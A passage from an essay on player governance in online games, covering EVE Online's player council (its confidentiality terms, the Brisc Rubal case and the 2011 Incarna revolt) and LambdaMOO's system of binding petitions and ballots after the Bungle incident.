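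The votes had been useful, however, because they gave players without connections a route to the council and left a public record of what it had supported. Under the new system, a player needed to know a member, or at least to write a message that a busy member would answer. Ireland found that some members followed opinion in chat channels run by their own alliances, where most people already agreed with them. Óskarsson had designed the council around public argument among players, but direct messages excluded other players from the discussion.

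Meanwhile, during the fourth council's term, CCP had given the council a formal place in its planning by making it a "stakeholder", a term from the company's software development method. Teams at CCP worked in short fixed periods, each with its own list of tasks, and stakeholders were consulted about what should go on the lists. The marketing department was also a stakeholder, and the council now competed with such departments for programmers' time.

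Council members gave a ranked list of requests to a CCP employee, who argued for it at the planning meetings. Stephan Pirson, who sat on several councils, told Thomsen that the employee did a good job but that members could not answer other departments' arguments or adjust their requests during the discussion. A member at the meetings could have offered to drop one request to save another.

The seventh council spent much of its term trying to establish what stakeholder status meant in practice. As an experiment, CCP attached members to one development team, which built a new bounty hunting system. Both sides admitted mistakes, but members had at least worked on a feature from early in its development. The word "stakeholder" does not appear in the company's current terms.

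### The current terms

On its current rules page, which still uses the name CCP, the company promises members regular online meetings with developers, access to selected internal sites and direct contact with teams across the business. It also pays for one five-day summit a year in Iceland, where members test features and give presentations. Members may also help make content for EVE's own channels, and they get free subscriptions for up to five accounts while they serve.

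If the company wants to raise the cost of building a class of warship, council members might first hear of it while the company is still choosing its priorities for the coming years. Designers might later discuss several versions with them, including some that never reach the game. Once programmers are at work, members may see the exact costs and statistics, though usually only shortly before everyone else does.

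These terms give the council early notice of many plans, but the company chooses which ones. The company says it "will strive" for meaningful discussion and "may" share details of finished features, without guaranteeing either. Any member can request a summit session on a specific topic, which is close to a power to add items to the agenda. But the company does not promise to answer proposals or to explain why it rejects them.

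The company says it will never require council members to defend its views. A member who thinks the warship change is a mistake can keep saying so once the change is public, but the non-disclosure agreement applies until then. Members must treat every discussion with the company as private until both sides agree to release it, and must check with the company if unsure. They also need the consent of everyone involved before they reveal what council members have said to each other.

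The White Paper no longer applies. It was never a contract, and CCP could revise it, as it did in 2013. But it contained an argument for giving players influence, which a council could quote to the company. The current page describes the council's job without making that argument.

### Influence without command

Ireland's thesis is the most detailed study of how council members worked within such limits. The main research ran from April 2012 to April 2013. Ireland joined a fairly neutral player group with about 1,700 active members, then contacted council members by in-game mail, as any other player would. Those who replied gave interviews by voice, video or text, and a few met Ireland in person. Ireland found ordinary players to interview through introductions from earlier interviewees, and CCP allowed interviews with a few developers.

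The non-disclosure agreements limited what both members and developers could say, and one source would talk only in the game's chat system, in case CCP later wanted to check what had been said. Ireland also had no access to the Skype channel where much of the work took place. Published minutes, forum posts and members' blogs filled some of the gaps. Most sources appear only as "an informant", so a reader often cannot tell whether two quotations come from the same person. The timing also matters because fieldwork began soon after the sixth council left office. The protests of 2011 had made that council famous, and players tended to judge its successor against it.

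Ireland concluded that members could influence CCP but not command it. Hans Jagerblitzen, who served on the seventh council, wrote that members had an audience with the company and that influence was "earned, not granted". Developers did not have to deal with the council. Players named one team Team Awesome because it showed little interest in members' opinions and spent so much of each summit praising its own work.

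A member who wanted influence therefore had to win over individual developers, and could lose support among players by doing so. The fifth council tried to report its work openly, but this made developers nervous because players tended to blame any unpopular feature on whichever developer had announced it. The seventh council worked closely with CCP and avoided public fights. Within three months players were calling it a failure, and one blogger complained that "our union just got taken over by the employers".

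EVE's culture partly explains this reaction. Most of its alliances are at war and run as dictatorships, and players expect leaders to produce quick results. But the blogger made a valid point that would apply in any world. When a council can succeed only by staying on good terms with developers, players cannot easily tell whether it is cooperating or giving in.

### What voters cannot see

Secrecy makes the difficulty worse, though the company has good reasons for it. Players can profit from advance news of a change in EVE, for example by buying a stock of warships before they become more expensive to build and selling them at the new price. Developers also discuss unfinished ideas more freely when they know their words will not appear on a forum. Without a non-disclosure agreement, CCP would probably tell members very little until its plans were final.

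But voters need some of the same information to judge the people they elected. For example, a member might promise to protect miners in high-security space. Developers then plan to cut miners' income by 20%, the member argues against it for weeks, and the company settles on 10%. Players see only an announcement that mining will pay less, so as far as they can tell, the member broke the promise. They also can't distinguish this member from a colleague who never defended the miners, because both have the same public record.

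The member could try to claim credit after the announcement, but Gregory Russo, who wrote about this problem in 2012, thought that would hardly help, because players would see it as sleazy politics or an attempt to take credit for CCP's work. Conversely, a lazy member can hint at having fought hard in private, and colleagues who know better may not be free to contradict the story.

The New Statesman (2013) was more positive, writing that voters had "full transparency" over whether members kept their promises because CCP published minutes of each summit. The minutes certainly helped. The seventh council released more than a hundred pages of them, with many remarks attributed by name, so voters who read them could see who had argued for what.

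"Full transparency" is too strong, however, because CCP reviewed everything the council released, and the minutes covered the summits but not the daily conversations between them. Ireland reports that in 2011 CCP staff tried to insert marketing language into the minutes of an emergency summit, and that members refused to approve them. Members had shown that they could withhold approval from a misleading record, but voters had no record of the summit until the minutes came out months late.

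The current terms do not mention minutes. They state that players should be able to tell what kind of opportunity the council has had to give feedback, but not what any member did with it. Once a change is live, advance knowledge of it no longer has market value, so the company could release the discussion without much harm, at least with developers' names removed. The terms allow this if both sides agree.

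### Who watches the developers

The non-disclosure agreement also affects the task for which players first wanted a council, because members who learned of another case like T20's could not simply announce it. Under the terms, members are to report any suspected misconduct, by other members or by the company, to the council's manager, a company employee who posts as CCP Swift. According to wilhelm2451, Swift also presented the results of the 2026 election. The company gives members no other contact for complaints, even complaints about the manager.

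The early council came closest to an auditing role in January 2009, after some players had found a flaw that let them create valuable items for nothing. CCP showed council members a 30-page report on the flaw. The members concluded that it was an accident and that CCP had dealt with it properly, and they told other players so. Óskarsson called this extremely valuable to the company.

It was also valuable to players, because members had no obligation to vouch for CCP and would have damaged their own reputations by vouching for a lie. But CCP wrote the report and chose to show it to the members, and reviewers who see only the documents a company selects can catch careless mistakes but will usually miss deliberate concealment.

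By 2011 members described the job differently. Robert Woodhead, then on the council, told Thomsen that members had a duty, in Pétursson's words, to "call bullshit" on CCP. Woodhead explained this as offering an outside view when the company was about to make a wrong choice, which is advice on design. Ireland also found that as the scandal receded, members thought less about oversight and more about whether they could get anything done.

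In 2013 Darius III, a member of the seventh council, leaked logs from the council's Skype channel and claimed that they showed misconduct by a CCP developer. He had to break the council's confidentiality to make the accusation public, and CCP itself investigated it. Most players dismissed the leak as a bid for attention, partly because Darius III had been absent for most of the term.

It is also unclear whether a council would have caught T20. CCP's own staff found the blueprints, and the public learned of them from a spy who had no duty of confidentiality. If a council had existed in the summer of 2006, CCP might have told its members about the case and required them to keep it secret. They could then have pressed privately for a harsher penalty or resigned in protest without saying why. To do more, a council would need the rights to inspect records of staff activity and to publish what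 it found, neither of which EVE's council has.

### Removing members

The company's power over council members is much clearer. In one of the first cases, in 2009, a member of the third council used information from a visit to Iceland to make money on the game's market. He admitted it, apologised and resigned. Woodhead said the member had apparently had a few beers too many. Óskarsson called the offence minor and said that CCP had expected something like it and had a procedure ready. Thomsen also mentions a member whom CCP had forced out by 2011 for breaking the non-disclosure agreement.

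The most serious case turned out to be a mistake. On April 8, 2019, CCP announced that Brisc Rubal, a member of the thirteenth council, had passed confidential information to someone in his alliance, and that another alliance member had used it to trade (announcement reproduced in EVE News 24, 2019). CCP removed Brisc Rubal from the council, barred him from future elections and permanently banned all his accounts. It also banned two other players for a year and confiscated what it said were their illicit gains.

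CCP said the council itself had reported the matter as a threat to its integrity. The case attracted attention outside the game, including from PCGamesInsider.biz (2019), because Brisc Rubal was Brian Schoeneman, a Republican politician in the United States, and he was accused of insider trading under his real name. Schoeneman denied the accusation.

Within ten days CCP had reopened the case. Its *Interim Statement on Brisc Rubal Follow-up Investigation* said that the company had talked further with those affected and was checking its evidence. On April 25, *Final Statement On Brisc Rubal Follow Up Investigation* (CCP Grendel, 2019) announced that none of the three players had broken the agreement or used privileged information. The original finding had rested on "unsubstantiated assumptions". CCP apologised to the three players, the rest of the council and players in general. It returned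 the accounts and confiscated property, and Schoeneman got his seat back, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Banned Republican politician restored to EVE Online council following investigation*.

CCP deserves credit for reversing itself in 17 days and plainly admitting the error. But the company made the decision at every stage. The council could report a suspicion but had no say in the verdict, and CCP apologized to the other members only for failing to work with them carefully enough. Schoeneman could protest in public, and his professional reputation made his protest harder to ignore than one from a member known only by a character's name would have been.

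CCP had treated T20, a developer, more leniently than it later treated a council member. When it found that T20 had taken blueprints, it kept the matter quiet and apparently let him keep his job. Twelve years later it wrongly found that the council member had leaked information, announced the finding at once and took away everything he had in the game. Pétursson had called the leniency towards T20 a departure from normal practice, so the two cases do not prove a double standard. They do show that CCP could keep a developer's case private, and that nobody outside the company could have overruled its decision in either case.

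CCP promised in 2019 to change its procedures so that nothing similar would happen again. Under the current terms, members can receive official reprimands, and continued bad behaviour can lead to dismissal. The terms give dismissed members no right of appeal.

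## When EVE's council changed the company's course, and when it did not

Most of the players Ireland interviewed thought the sixth council had achieved more than any other, whatever their opinion of its methods. It earned this reputation in 2011, in a dispute over an expansion called Incarna. The dispute ended with CCP's chief executive apologising and the company going back to work on spaceships. But CCP might well have given way even without a council, because by then thousands of players had cancelled subscriptions, someone inside CCP had leaked embarrassing documents, and the press was following the story.

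### Warnings without effect

The fifth council began its term in a dispute with CCP. In July 2010 its chairwoman, Mynxee, told Engadget (2010) that players were "extremely disillusioned" after reading the minutes of a summit. She said the council had followed CCP's process faithfully but was still "being put off, ignored". Another member, TeaDaze, pointed out that becoming a stakeholder had never guaranteed the council any fixes.

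According to CCP's *CSM meeting minutes*, members told the company in December that it had become more receptive to their ideas. CCP also let them try planning one team's work. Designers brought the team's draft backlog, about 200 points of work, and gave each of the nine members ten tokens to assign to features, with each token covering one point. Partway through, the designers announced that the team had lost a programmer and removed 30 points of possible work. Members then helped set the team's initial priorities.

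*CSM December Summit* (CCP Diagoras, 2011) lists two sessions on Incarna at the same summit. CCP had announced the project in 2007. Before Incarna, a player appeared in EVE as a ship and a small portrait. CCP planned to give each player a human body that could eventually walk around inside space stations, and to open a shop selling clothes for it.

Council members raised serious concerns about the expansion, and Ireland reports that CCP did not address them. In March 2011, just before CCP announced the winners of the next election, the council published an open letter about its growing rift with the company. One of Ireland's sources said, in stronger language, that nobody had cared.

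Ireland's explanation is that CCP had increasingly left the council out. That can only be part of the explanation, because members had discussed Incarna with developers six months before its release. But they objected late, when CCP had already spent more than three years on the feature and had strong reasons to finish it.

The fifth council also had little standing among null-sec players. When CCP proposed changes to jump bridges, which alliances use to move ships quickly through dangerous territory, few council members knew enough about null-sec to give practical advice. One source told Ireland that the council had become "an active detriment to the game". The alliances responded by taking control of the sixth council.

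### Fifty-two monocles

CCP released Incarna on June 21, 2011. According to PC Gamer's *How greedy microtransactions sparked EVE Online's disastrous Summer of Rage*, an extract from a history by Andrew Groen, the promised stations amounted to a single room of about 10 by 15 feet. It ran badly on many computers and replaced the hangar view where players liked to look at their ships. Orland (2011) reported that the new shop charged from $12.50 to more than $60 per item. The most notorious item was a monocle, which cost $68 according to Ireland and about $70 according to PC Gamer. Other players could see it only in the owner's forum portrait.

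The next day someone leaked the May issue of *Fearless*, CCP's internal newsletter, which had "Greed is Good?" on its cover. The editor called EVE a "Golden Goose" that ought to sell virtual goods to help pay for the company's other games. Ireland describes an article that proposed extending such sales to the rest of EVE, a change that might have let players buy an advantage in combat. Players who had spent years training characters and building alliances were furious.

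The Mittani, who led Goonswarm and chaired the sixth council, had seen the newsletter about a month earlier. In Engadget's *EVE Online press conference answers vital questions* (2011), he recalled saying at the time that it would "explode" if it got out.

On June 23 Pétursson sent an e-mail to all of CCP's staff, which also leaked. He reported that the shop had sold 52 monocles in 40 hours and that they had brought in more money than any other item. At $68 each, those sales came to about $3,500. He wrote that this was one of those moments to look at what players "do and less of what they say".

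Thousands of players gathered in Jita, the game's main market, and fired at an indestructible statue until the servers slowed down. Thousands also cancelled their spare accounts. CCP eventually lost about 8% of its subscriptions. PC Gamer reports that there were more than 500,000 subscriptions before the revolt, each costing $15 a month. The loss would have been worth around $600,000 a month if everyone paid full price.

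### The emergency summit

In *The realities of EVE*, senior producer Arnar Gylfason denied that CCP had ever planned to sell "gold ammo", the players' name for superior ammunition bought with real money. He asked players to send their concerns to the council and declined to say more until he had met its members. CCP flew the members who could attend to Reykjavik for talks on June 30 and July 1.

CCP Navigator (2011), in *Accord reached at CCP's special summit*, published statements from both sides the following day. CCP's commitments were fairly modest:

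| Complaint | CCP's response |
|---|---|
| CCP might sell advantages in combat | It had no such plans, and would show the council any borderline proposal at the earliest possible stage |
| The shop was too expensive | It would explain its pricing and add cheaper items |
| Incarna had replaced the hangar | It would bring back "ship spinning", the pastime of rotating one's docked ship, in some form at a later date |
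| Computers struggled to run several accounts at once | It would work out what hardware players needed |

CCP made no concession on the issue that had frightened players most, the sale of such advantages, because it denied having planned to sell them. The council tried to get CCP to promise never to do so. The company refused, The Mittani said in Gamereactor's *The Mittani*, and he sympathised with Vile Rat, a council member who had missed the summit and thought CCP should commit to "never". The agreement also left out DUST 514 and World of Darkness, the two other games CCP was developing with money from EVE.

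CCP's managers did not act as though they had lost. At a press conference with The Mittani a few days later, Gylfason called the revolt "a bit of noise" and said that EVE's playerbase had never been bigger. The Mittani, who had seen detailed cancellation figures, was more worried. He said that new players would always come, but that the council had gone to Reykjavik to stop veterans from leaving, because veterans provided much of what other players did in the game. Pétursson blamed "misinterpretation of internal material", according to MCV's *Eve Online uproar went too far, says company CEO Hilmar Pétursson*.

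### From accord to apology

The summit minutes did not appear until September 9. Neither side could publish them without the other's approval, and CCP Xhagen (2011) explained in *CSM Special Summit* that both had strong opinions about the content and tone. The minutes did little to reassure anyone. Jade Constantine, who had chaired the first council, thought they showed CCP "deciding to ignore all feedback" and complained that the company had announced no real changes since the summit.

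The Mittani also turned against CCP after the accord. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Eve's CSM Fight Back, And Some Thoughts* quotes him as writing "We will not stand idly by as an alliance" while subscription money went to waste. He was making the threat on behalf of Goonswarm, whose members paid for thousands of accounts, and not the council, which had no subscriptions to withhold.

On October 5 Pétursson published an apology, which Ten Ton Hammer's *CCP CEO Apologizes to EVE Players, New Expansion Announced* (2011) reported. He took most of the blame himself and admitted that "red flags" from staff and players "went unheeded", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *CCP CEO Says A Big Sorry*. He also called the launch of the shop "rather pointless", according to GameBanshee's *EVE Online Letter to Players and Winter Expansion Detailed*.

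Gylfason announced the same day that all of EVE's development teams would return to working on spaceships. Their winter expansion, Crucible, included many repairs and improvements. CCP also laid off about 120 of its 600 employees. Many of them worked in Atlanta on World of Darkness and had played no part in setting the price of monocles.

### How much the council contributed

Ireland argues that the sixth council succeeded because its members behaved like leaders of an EVE alliance at war. They identified bad publicity and falling revenue as the company's weak points and used their press contacts to make both worse. Some of Ireland's interviewees disagreed. One said that "CCP only pays attention to the media", and others thought the council had no power of its own.

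Ireland acknowledges taking a good deal of the analysis from a 2012 blog post by The Mittani, the council's chairman. Ireland found the post consistent with interviews and other sources, but those sources may not be fully independent of him. Another of Ireland's informants said that the chairman was "basically puppeteering" the other members, who spoke in public only through him, while alliances repeated the council's messages to their own members. Players who later described the council's triumph could easily have been repeating what the chairman had told them. He also had an obvious interest in promoting this account, since he stood for re-election in 2012.

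His interviews from July 2011 are better evidence, because he gave them before anyone knew how the dispute would end, and his claims in them are more modest. He told Gamereactor that CCP had called the summit because players were rioting. He said that "CCP listens to unsubs" and that the company knew players would cancel their subscriptions unless it kept them content by improving the core game.

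The fifth council's experience supports him. In 2010 its members complained when players were already angry, and CCP became more receptive. The Mittani considered that dispute possibly the fifth council's "finest moment". Some months later much the same people objected to Incarna, which players had not yet seen, and CCP carried on. Since the membership had hardly changed, the difference in players' mood is a natural explanation. (It isn't the only one, because CCP had staked far more on Incarna than on the older features that players wanted it to fix in 2010.)

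Comparing the fifth council with the sixth is harder, because the sixth had better-known members backed by large alliances, and players also revolted during its term. Its meeting with CCP in May 2011, before the revolt, gives some evidence of its influence without one. CCP still released Incarna a month later. But The Mittani said that CCP had finished planning the expansion before his council took office and that members left the May summit satisfied on most topics, so they do not seem to have tried very hard to stop it.

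Much of the pressure on CCP came from outside the council. Players cancelled their subscriptions, and someone inside the company leaked the newsletter and the e-mail. The Mittani had seen the newsletter weeks earlier, but it had no effect on the public until someone passed it to the press. The council did not start the press coverage either. Gamereactor's *The Trial of EVE Online* reports that CCP decided to fly the council members in because the crisis was growing and had begun to reach the mainstream press.

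Accounts differ on when the cancellations happened. Ireland places the 8% loss barely three weeks after the minutes came out in September, which would make the council's long fight over the wording of the minutes a possible cause. PC Gamer attributes the loss to the revolt as a whole. Since The Mittani had seen the cancellation figures by early July, at least some of the loss came well before the minutes were released.

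CCP also had reasons to retreat besides the monocle dispute. It was building two expensive games while subscriptions to its only successful one fell for the first time in almost ten years. It might have had to cut staff and concentrate on EVE even if the council had not gone to Reykjavik.

The council gave CCP someone to negotiate with. Within two days, a handful of elected members could read a confidential business plan and agree on which concessions would be acceptable, which thousands of players shooting at a statue could not do. Gylfason refused to comment until he had met the members, which suggests that the company valued being able to negotiate with them.

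Members could also vouch for CCP's plans, which the company showed them under a non-disclosure agreement. They announced that they were convinced CCP would sell only cosmetic items. Gylfason had already said the same, but players had little reason to believe him that week. In *CCP'S Press Conference About Micro-Transactions And Incarna (EVE Online)*, Space Junkie (2011) thought the summit had calmed and even pleased quite a few players.

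The accord probably helped CCP at least as much as it helped players. It calmed some of them when the company was under great pressure, and CCP made only fairly small commitments in return. The larger change came three months later. If the council had refused to endorse anything in July, CCP might have moved sooner, but it might also have lost many more subscribers, which council members who loved the game had reason to avoid. The Mittani said that anyone who trusts a corporation is a fool, and he doubted that a stronger promise would have settled matters.

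The council's most lasting contribution may have been telling CCP what to do instead. A cancelled subscription shows that a player is unhappy but is a poor guide to which features need work. In May, members had pressed CCP about the balance between ship types and about the enormous warships that were ruining large battles. CCP already had this advice when it returned to spaceships in October, and Ireland describes the resulting expansion as catering to the council's demands.

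On this evidence, the revolt probably made CCP change course, while the council shaped the July agreement and some of what CCP built afterwards. Andie Nordgren, later a senior producer on EVE, credited the players in a Waypoint interview looking back on the protests: "They pushed us to acknowledge what they wanted to see." As in Second Life's tax revolt, enough protesting customers could probably have won some kind of concession without a council.

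### Disputes without a revolt

The council has also had successes in quieter times. The Mittani claimed credit for time dilation, a feature that slows the game clock during huge battles so the servers can keep up, and for CCP's decision to keep adjusting the balance between ships. Players benefited from both changes. But he also said that everyone on both sides had recognised ship balance as a huge problem, so that example shows that the council could help CCP choose among good ideas, but not that CCP would follow advice it disliked.

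A later quarrel went much worse for the member involved. In Imperium News, a council member from Goonswarm described writing and sending off 42 pages on null-sec to prepare for the ninth council's first summit. In Iceland, one of the first things a developer said was that The Mittani was "a terrible person". Nearly two years later, the member announced a boycott of an entire winter summit.

This is one side's account, and a developer's rudeness does not prove that CCP ignored the 42 pages. The boycott is still a useful contrast with 2011, because a member who stays at home costs the company no revenue. The absence deprives CCP of some advice, which it may not miss, and voters of a representative in the discussions. When the sixth council refused to approve the summit minutes, by contrast, it withheld something CCP wanted, though its veto covered only the minutes.

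Design changes that hurt the council's strongest voters are a harder test of its influence. In 2026 the company released the Cradle of War update, which made it more difficult for alliances to move fleets quickly across space. wilhelm2451 (2026), in *EVE Online Layoffs as CCP/Fenris Reverts to it Pre-Acquisition Problems*, calls this "nerfing null sec", meaning deliberately weakening it, and notes that the company promoted the update with a press release.

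Null-sec's representatives may have achieved more than is apparent. Secrecy could be hiding a compromise here too, if the company softened a harsher plan after hearing from them. The company might also have been right to overrule them. Members from large alliances have an interest in keeping their fleets mobile, and players in smaller groups might welcome a game where a powerful neighbour takes longer to arrive.

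### The sale of the company

The Incarna dispute concerned how CCP should spend money from EVE. In 2026 the South Korean publisher Pearl Abyss sold CCP back to its management for $120 million. It had bought the company in 2018 for an estimated $180 million to $225 million, according to wilhelm2451. Pearl Abyss explained that CCP's "persistent operating losses" had burdened its finances. The next day Pétursson told players that the company "remains profitable". wilhelm2451 found the two statements hard to reconcile, and guessed that the old managers would go back to chasing new projects and laying people off when the projects failed.

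The company announced its independence under the name Fenris Creations on May 6. It said that only its ownership and governance would change, and promised no restructuring or layoffs. Kerr (2026) reported in *EVE Online developer Fenris Creations is cutting jobs after going independent* that the company was cutting jobs by early November. The Nosy Gamer puts the number at nine, all on the EVE Frontier team. Fenris said that its promise had reflected its plans at the time and that it had since reconsidered what that game needed.

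At the end of the month Fenris announced the 25 further job cuts in Reykjavik and proposed others in London. According to The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026), the cuts fell mostly on EVE Frontier and another spin-off, EVE Vanguard. The main EVE team was little affected, although Fenris also cut some departments that serve all three games.

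It is unclear whether Fenris consulted the council about any of this. Its November 30 statement does not mention the council, and neither do the reports by The Escapist and The Nosy Gamer. These omissions are weak evidence either way, because members who had been told about the sale or the cuts in confidence could not have said so. Companies also have good reasons to tell few people about such plans, since a leak could disrupt a sale and employees ought to learn that their jobs are at risk before a group of customers does.

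Fenris said that the London cuts were only proposals and that it would not make a final decision until it had consulted staff there. The council's terms give players no similar right to be consulted about a sale or a layoff, even though either can decide how many people work on the game and how much of its income goes elsewhere. The 2011 dispute was largely about how much income went elsewhere, and players forced that issue onto the agenda by cancelling their subscriptions.

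Players can look outside the council for information about the company's finances. Before the 2011 summit, The Mittani asked auditors and stock analysts he knew through the game to read several years of CCP's financial reports. Council meetings had not provided that kind of information, though he acknowledged that CCP might have supplied it if asked. He concluded from their work that CCP was selling virtual goods mainly to learn how, in case the industry moved that way, rather than for the revenue. In 2026, The Nosy Gamer searched company filings in Iceland and Britain to find out how many people Fenris employed.

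## LambdaMOO's binding petitions and ballots

The residents of LambdaMOO, Pavel Curtis's text world, had much more power than EVE Online's council, which has only ever been advisory. From 1993 to 1996 they could vote to change almost any rule or feature of their world, and the wizards, who administered it, had promised to carry out the result. In May 1996 the wizards withdrew the promise, saying it had been impossible to keep.

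### The wizards withdraw

In LambdaMOO's first two years, the wizards set the rules of conduct, settled quarrels and decided who deserved extra disk space for the things they built. They occasionally punished residents, in the worst cases by destroying their characters. *Virtual(ly) Law* (Mnookin, 1996) describes the wizards as benevolent dictators.

By late 1992 more than 800 people were connecting each week from almost 30 countries. On December 9, Curtis announced in a memo that the wizards were leaving "the discipline/manners/arbitration business". (Mnookin dates the memo to early 1993, but the wizards later gave the December date.) From then on they would act as systems programmers, keeping the database running and stopping anyone from gaining a wizard's powers without permission. Residents would have to handle everything else, "whether or not you independent adults wish it".

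Nobody had voted for the change in Curtis's memo, and he had not set up any body to take over from the wizards. Residents had no ballots or courts, and the wizards, the only people who could expel anyone, had just promised to stop making such decisions.

### The Bungle case

The gap became obvious about three months later, in an incident that Julian Dibbell, a technology writer for the Village Voice, recounted at the MIT Communications Forum in 1994. One Monday night in March 1993, a character called Mr. Bungle entered LambdaMOO's crowded living room with a "voodoo doll", a program that printed sentences about what other characters were doing. In a world made of text, such a sentence looks much like an action the character's owner chose. Bungle used the doll to describe several residents performing violent sexual acts on themselves and each other.

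People threw Bungle out of the room, but the doll worked from anywhere in the house. The attack ended only when Zippy, a veteran resident, arrived and used a program in the form of a gun to cage Bungle and silence the doll.

On the second day after the attack, one of the victims, who played as legba, asked the wizards to "toad" Bungle, which in LambdaMOO meant permanently deleting the character. Many residents agreed. But the wizards would act only if the community wanted it, and nobody had the authority to say whether it did.

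Residents met on the third day to argue about it. Some said nobody could punish Bungle because there was no rule against virtual rape, and they proposed a parliament and courts to make such rules. Others wanted the wizards to take charge again. A third group pointed out that anyone could use a "gag" command to hide Bungle's words from their own screen. This would not have helped the victims much, because everyone else in the living room would still have seen the sentences about them. The anarchists were in the most awkward position, because legba was one of them and wanted the expulsion.

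The meeting lasted for hours and reached no decision. One wizard who was there judged that a consensus existed anyway and quietly deleted Bungle. The wizard could claim to be carrying out the residents' wishes, but was relying on a personal judgment of what they were.

Curtis came back from a business trip the next day, read through the arguments, decided that residents needed a formal way to instruct the wizards, and created one by decree. *help manners*, an essay by a resident named Charles Stivale, includes a chronology in which the system of petitions and ballots took shape in the summer and autumn of 1993. Residents believed that the person behind Bungle had meanwhile returned as a character called Dr. Jest. The wizards deleted Dr. Jest too, after a formal hearing under a procedure that residents had voted for.

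### From a draft to working code

Residents could petition for any change that needed technical work to reach a social goal, including a change to the petition system itself. One petition that passed gave experienced residents a command to throw a badly behaved guest out of LambdaMOO for an hour. Under the rules Mnookin describes, as they stood in early 1996, a proposal like this would have gone through the following steps.

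A petition's author needed a registered character at least thirty days old. When the author created the petition, the software opened a mailing list where anyone could debate it. Residents could then sign because they liked the idea or thought it deserved a vote, but the software made them scroll through the whole text first. With ten signatures, the author could submit the petition to the wizards for "vetting".

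A wizard then checked it against five published criteria:

1. The subject was suitable for a petition.
2. The text was precise enough for the wizard to see how to implement it.
3. The change was technically feasible.
4. It was unlikely to endanger the working of the MOO.
5. It was unlikely to conflict with real-world laws or regulations.

The rules explicitly barred wizards from refusing a petition because they thought it was a bad idea.

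A petition that read only "let experienced residents remove annoying guests" would probably have failed the second test, because a programmer would need to know how many months make a resident experienced and whether one person may remove ten guests in a row. Guests also had no lasting identity in LambdaMOO, so an hour-long ban would presumably have to cover the computer or network they had connected from, which could shut out other people at the same university.

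A wizard who refused a petition explained why on its mailing list, and the author could revise and resubmit it, potentially over several rounds. A wizard also wrote notes before the vote on how the code would work, so residents could see roughly what they would get.

After vetting, a petition needed signatures equal to 5% of the average number of votes cast on all ballots. The ballots through 1996 for which Mnookin gives complete tallies drew about 700 to 1,100 votes each, which suggests a threshold of roughly 35 to 55 signatures. A petition that did not collect enough signatures in time expired.

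Amy Bruckman, the founder of MediaMOO, gave a very different figure at the MIT Communications Forum in 1994, when she said that a petition needed 177 signatures from a community of 8,000. The 5% rule would give 177 only if the average ballot had drawn 3,540 votes, more than twice the record turnout LambdaMOO reached in 1997. The 1994 threshold was probably calculated differently, and the later rule made it much easier to get a proposal onto the ballot.

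Voting lasted two weeks. Residents could change their votes as often as they liked, but the software hid the totals until the end, which discouraged tactical voting. To pass, a proposal needed at least two votes in favour for each vote against. Abstentions did not count, so one ballot passed in 1996 with 321 votes in favour, 111 against and 272 abstentions.

A wizard then had to add the new command to LambdaMOO's code. Mnookin cites three ballots on removing guests, including "@Boot2" and "FixBoot", so the first attempt evidently did not settle the matter.

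### What residents passed and rejected

By February 1, 1996, residents had approved 44 ballots, or about three every two months since the system began. Many dealt with practical matters such as sharing disk space and limiting population growth. One let residents ban people they disliked from their rooms and objects. Another added a paragraph to the official guide to conduct, under which a single act of sexual harassment could lead to permanent expulsion.

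In some purely symbolic ballots, residents declared the ballot system legitimate and resolved to burn a homophobic petition in effigy. They also banned petition authors from offering special treatment in exchange for signatures.

In the early days the main difficulty was reaching a vote at all. Bruckman counted 21 active petitions in March 1994 but only one open ballot, and said that almost every ballot passed. Later, residents voted on more divisive proposals and often rejected them. Mnookin gives these tallies:

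| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion as the recommended penalty for virtual rape | 541 | 379 | 167 | 59% |
| No disputes based only on the content of speech | 269 | 337 | not given | 44% |
| Toy bats as an alternative to formal hearings | 345 | 376 | 268 | 48% |
| A mocking label for authors of political petitions | 304 | 404 | 253 | 43% |
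| Consent to the wizards' return to social decisions (1996) | 321 | 111 | 272 | 74% |
| Shutdown of LambdaMOO (1997) | 95 | 1,406 | 68 | 6% |

The first of these proposals came partly out of the Bungle case. It needed 614 of the 920 votes cast for or against and fell 73 short. Its author tried to separate acts from speech. Describing an assault with the "emote" command counted as an act, while similar words inside quotation marks generally counted as speech. Stivale voted against the proposal because he thought it left the line between abuse and playfulness too vague.

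The toy bats were partly a protest. Residents who opted in could hit other participants they found offensive, and enough hits would banish the target for 24 hours. Mnookin divides LambdaMOO's activists into "formalizers", who wanted stronger courts and written rights, and "resisters", who thought people were taking a game far too seriously. The resisters wrote the bats proposal and another that would have labeled anyone who wrote a vetted political petition by making them appear in a boring suit and an ugly tie for three weeks.

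None of the resisters' ballots won even a simple majority. The formalizers won majorities for a bill of rights and for an elected court, but not the two-thirds they needed. Their most ambitious plan combined a long list of rights with a legislative forum open to everyone. It was discussed for more than a year but never reached a vote, because the wizards found too many of its details unclear.

Residents also used petitions against each other. A 1994 ballot to expel Sunny, an outspoken critic of the people who ran LambdaMOO's institutions, failed. At the end of 1995, when the software was about to delete Sunny's character for inactivity, someone proposed a ballot to preserve it permanently. According to *help manners*, Sunny logged in at the last moment to thank everyone, which made the vote unnecessary. The two-to-one rule made it harder for a majority to turn on an unpopular individual.

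### What the wizards kept

These votes were binding, but only wizards, whom Curtis appointed, could make the changes that residents had voted for. Wizards could also read and alter any resident's programs, look up the e-mail address behind a character, remove anyone, or erase the entire world.

Vetting gave wizards more discretion than the five criteria might suggest. One petition would have let residents settle disputes with a game of Scrabble. A wizard refused to vet it because two friends could invent a dispute and agree that the winner would receive extra disk space, bypassing the normal rules for allocating it. The objection was sensible, and since disk space was scarce, the loophole could perhaps count as a threat to the working of the MOO. But the refusal also looks a lot like an opinion on whether the proposal was wise, which the rules told wizards to keep to themselves.

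Wizards gained further influence when they turned a ballot's wording into code, since, as Mnookin points out, whoever implements a decision must also interpret it. The notes that wizards published before each vote limited this power somewhat, because residents could reject an interpretation along with the proposal. But the notes could not cover every case, and nobody had the authority to settle disagreements about laws that had already passed. Residents argued furiously, for example, over whether the guide to conduct was enforceable law or just advice on courtesy.

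The Judicial Review Board, an elected court that the formalizers proposed in the spring of 1995, would have had that authority. It could also have heard challenges to a wizard's refusal to vet a petition or to the way a wizard had implemented one. To bring a case, a resident would have needed a direct interest in it or fifteen signatures. The board could not have forced the wizards to carry out its rulings, but they would have found an elected court harder to ignore than a complaint on a mailing list.

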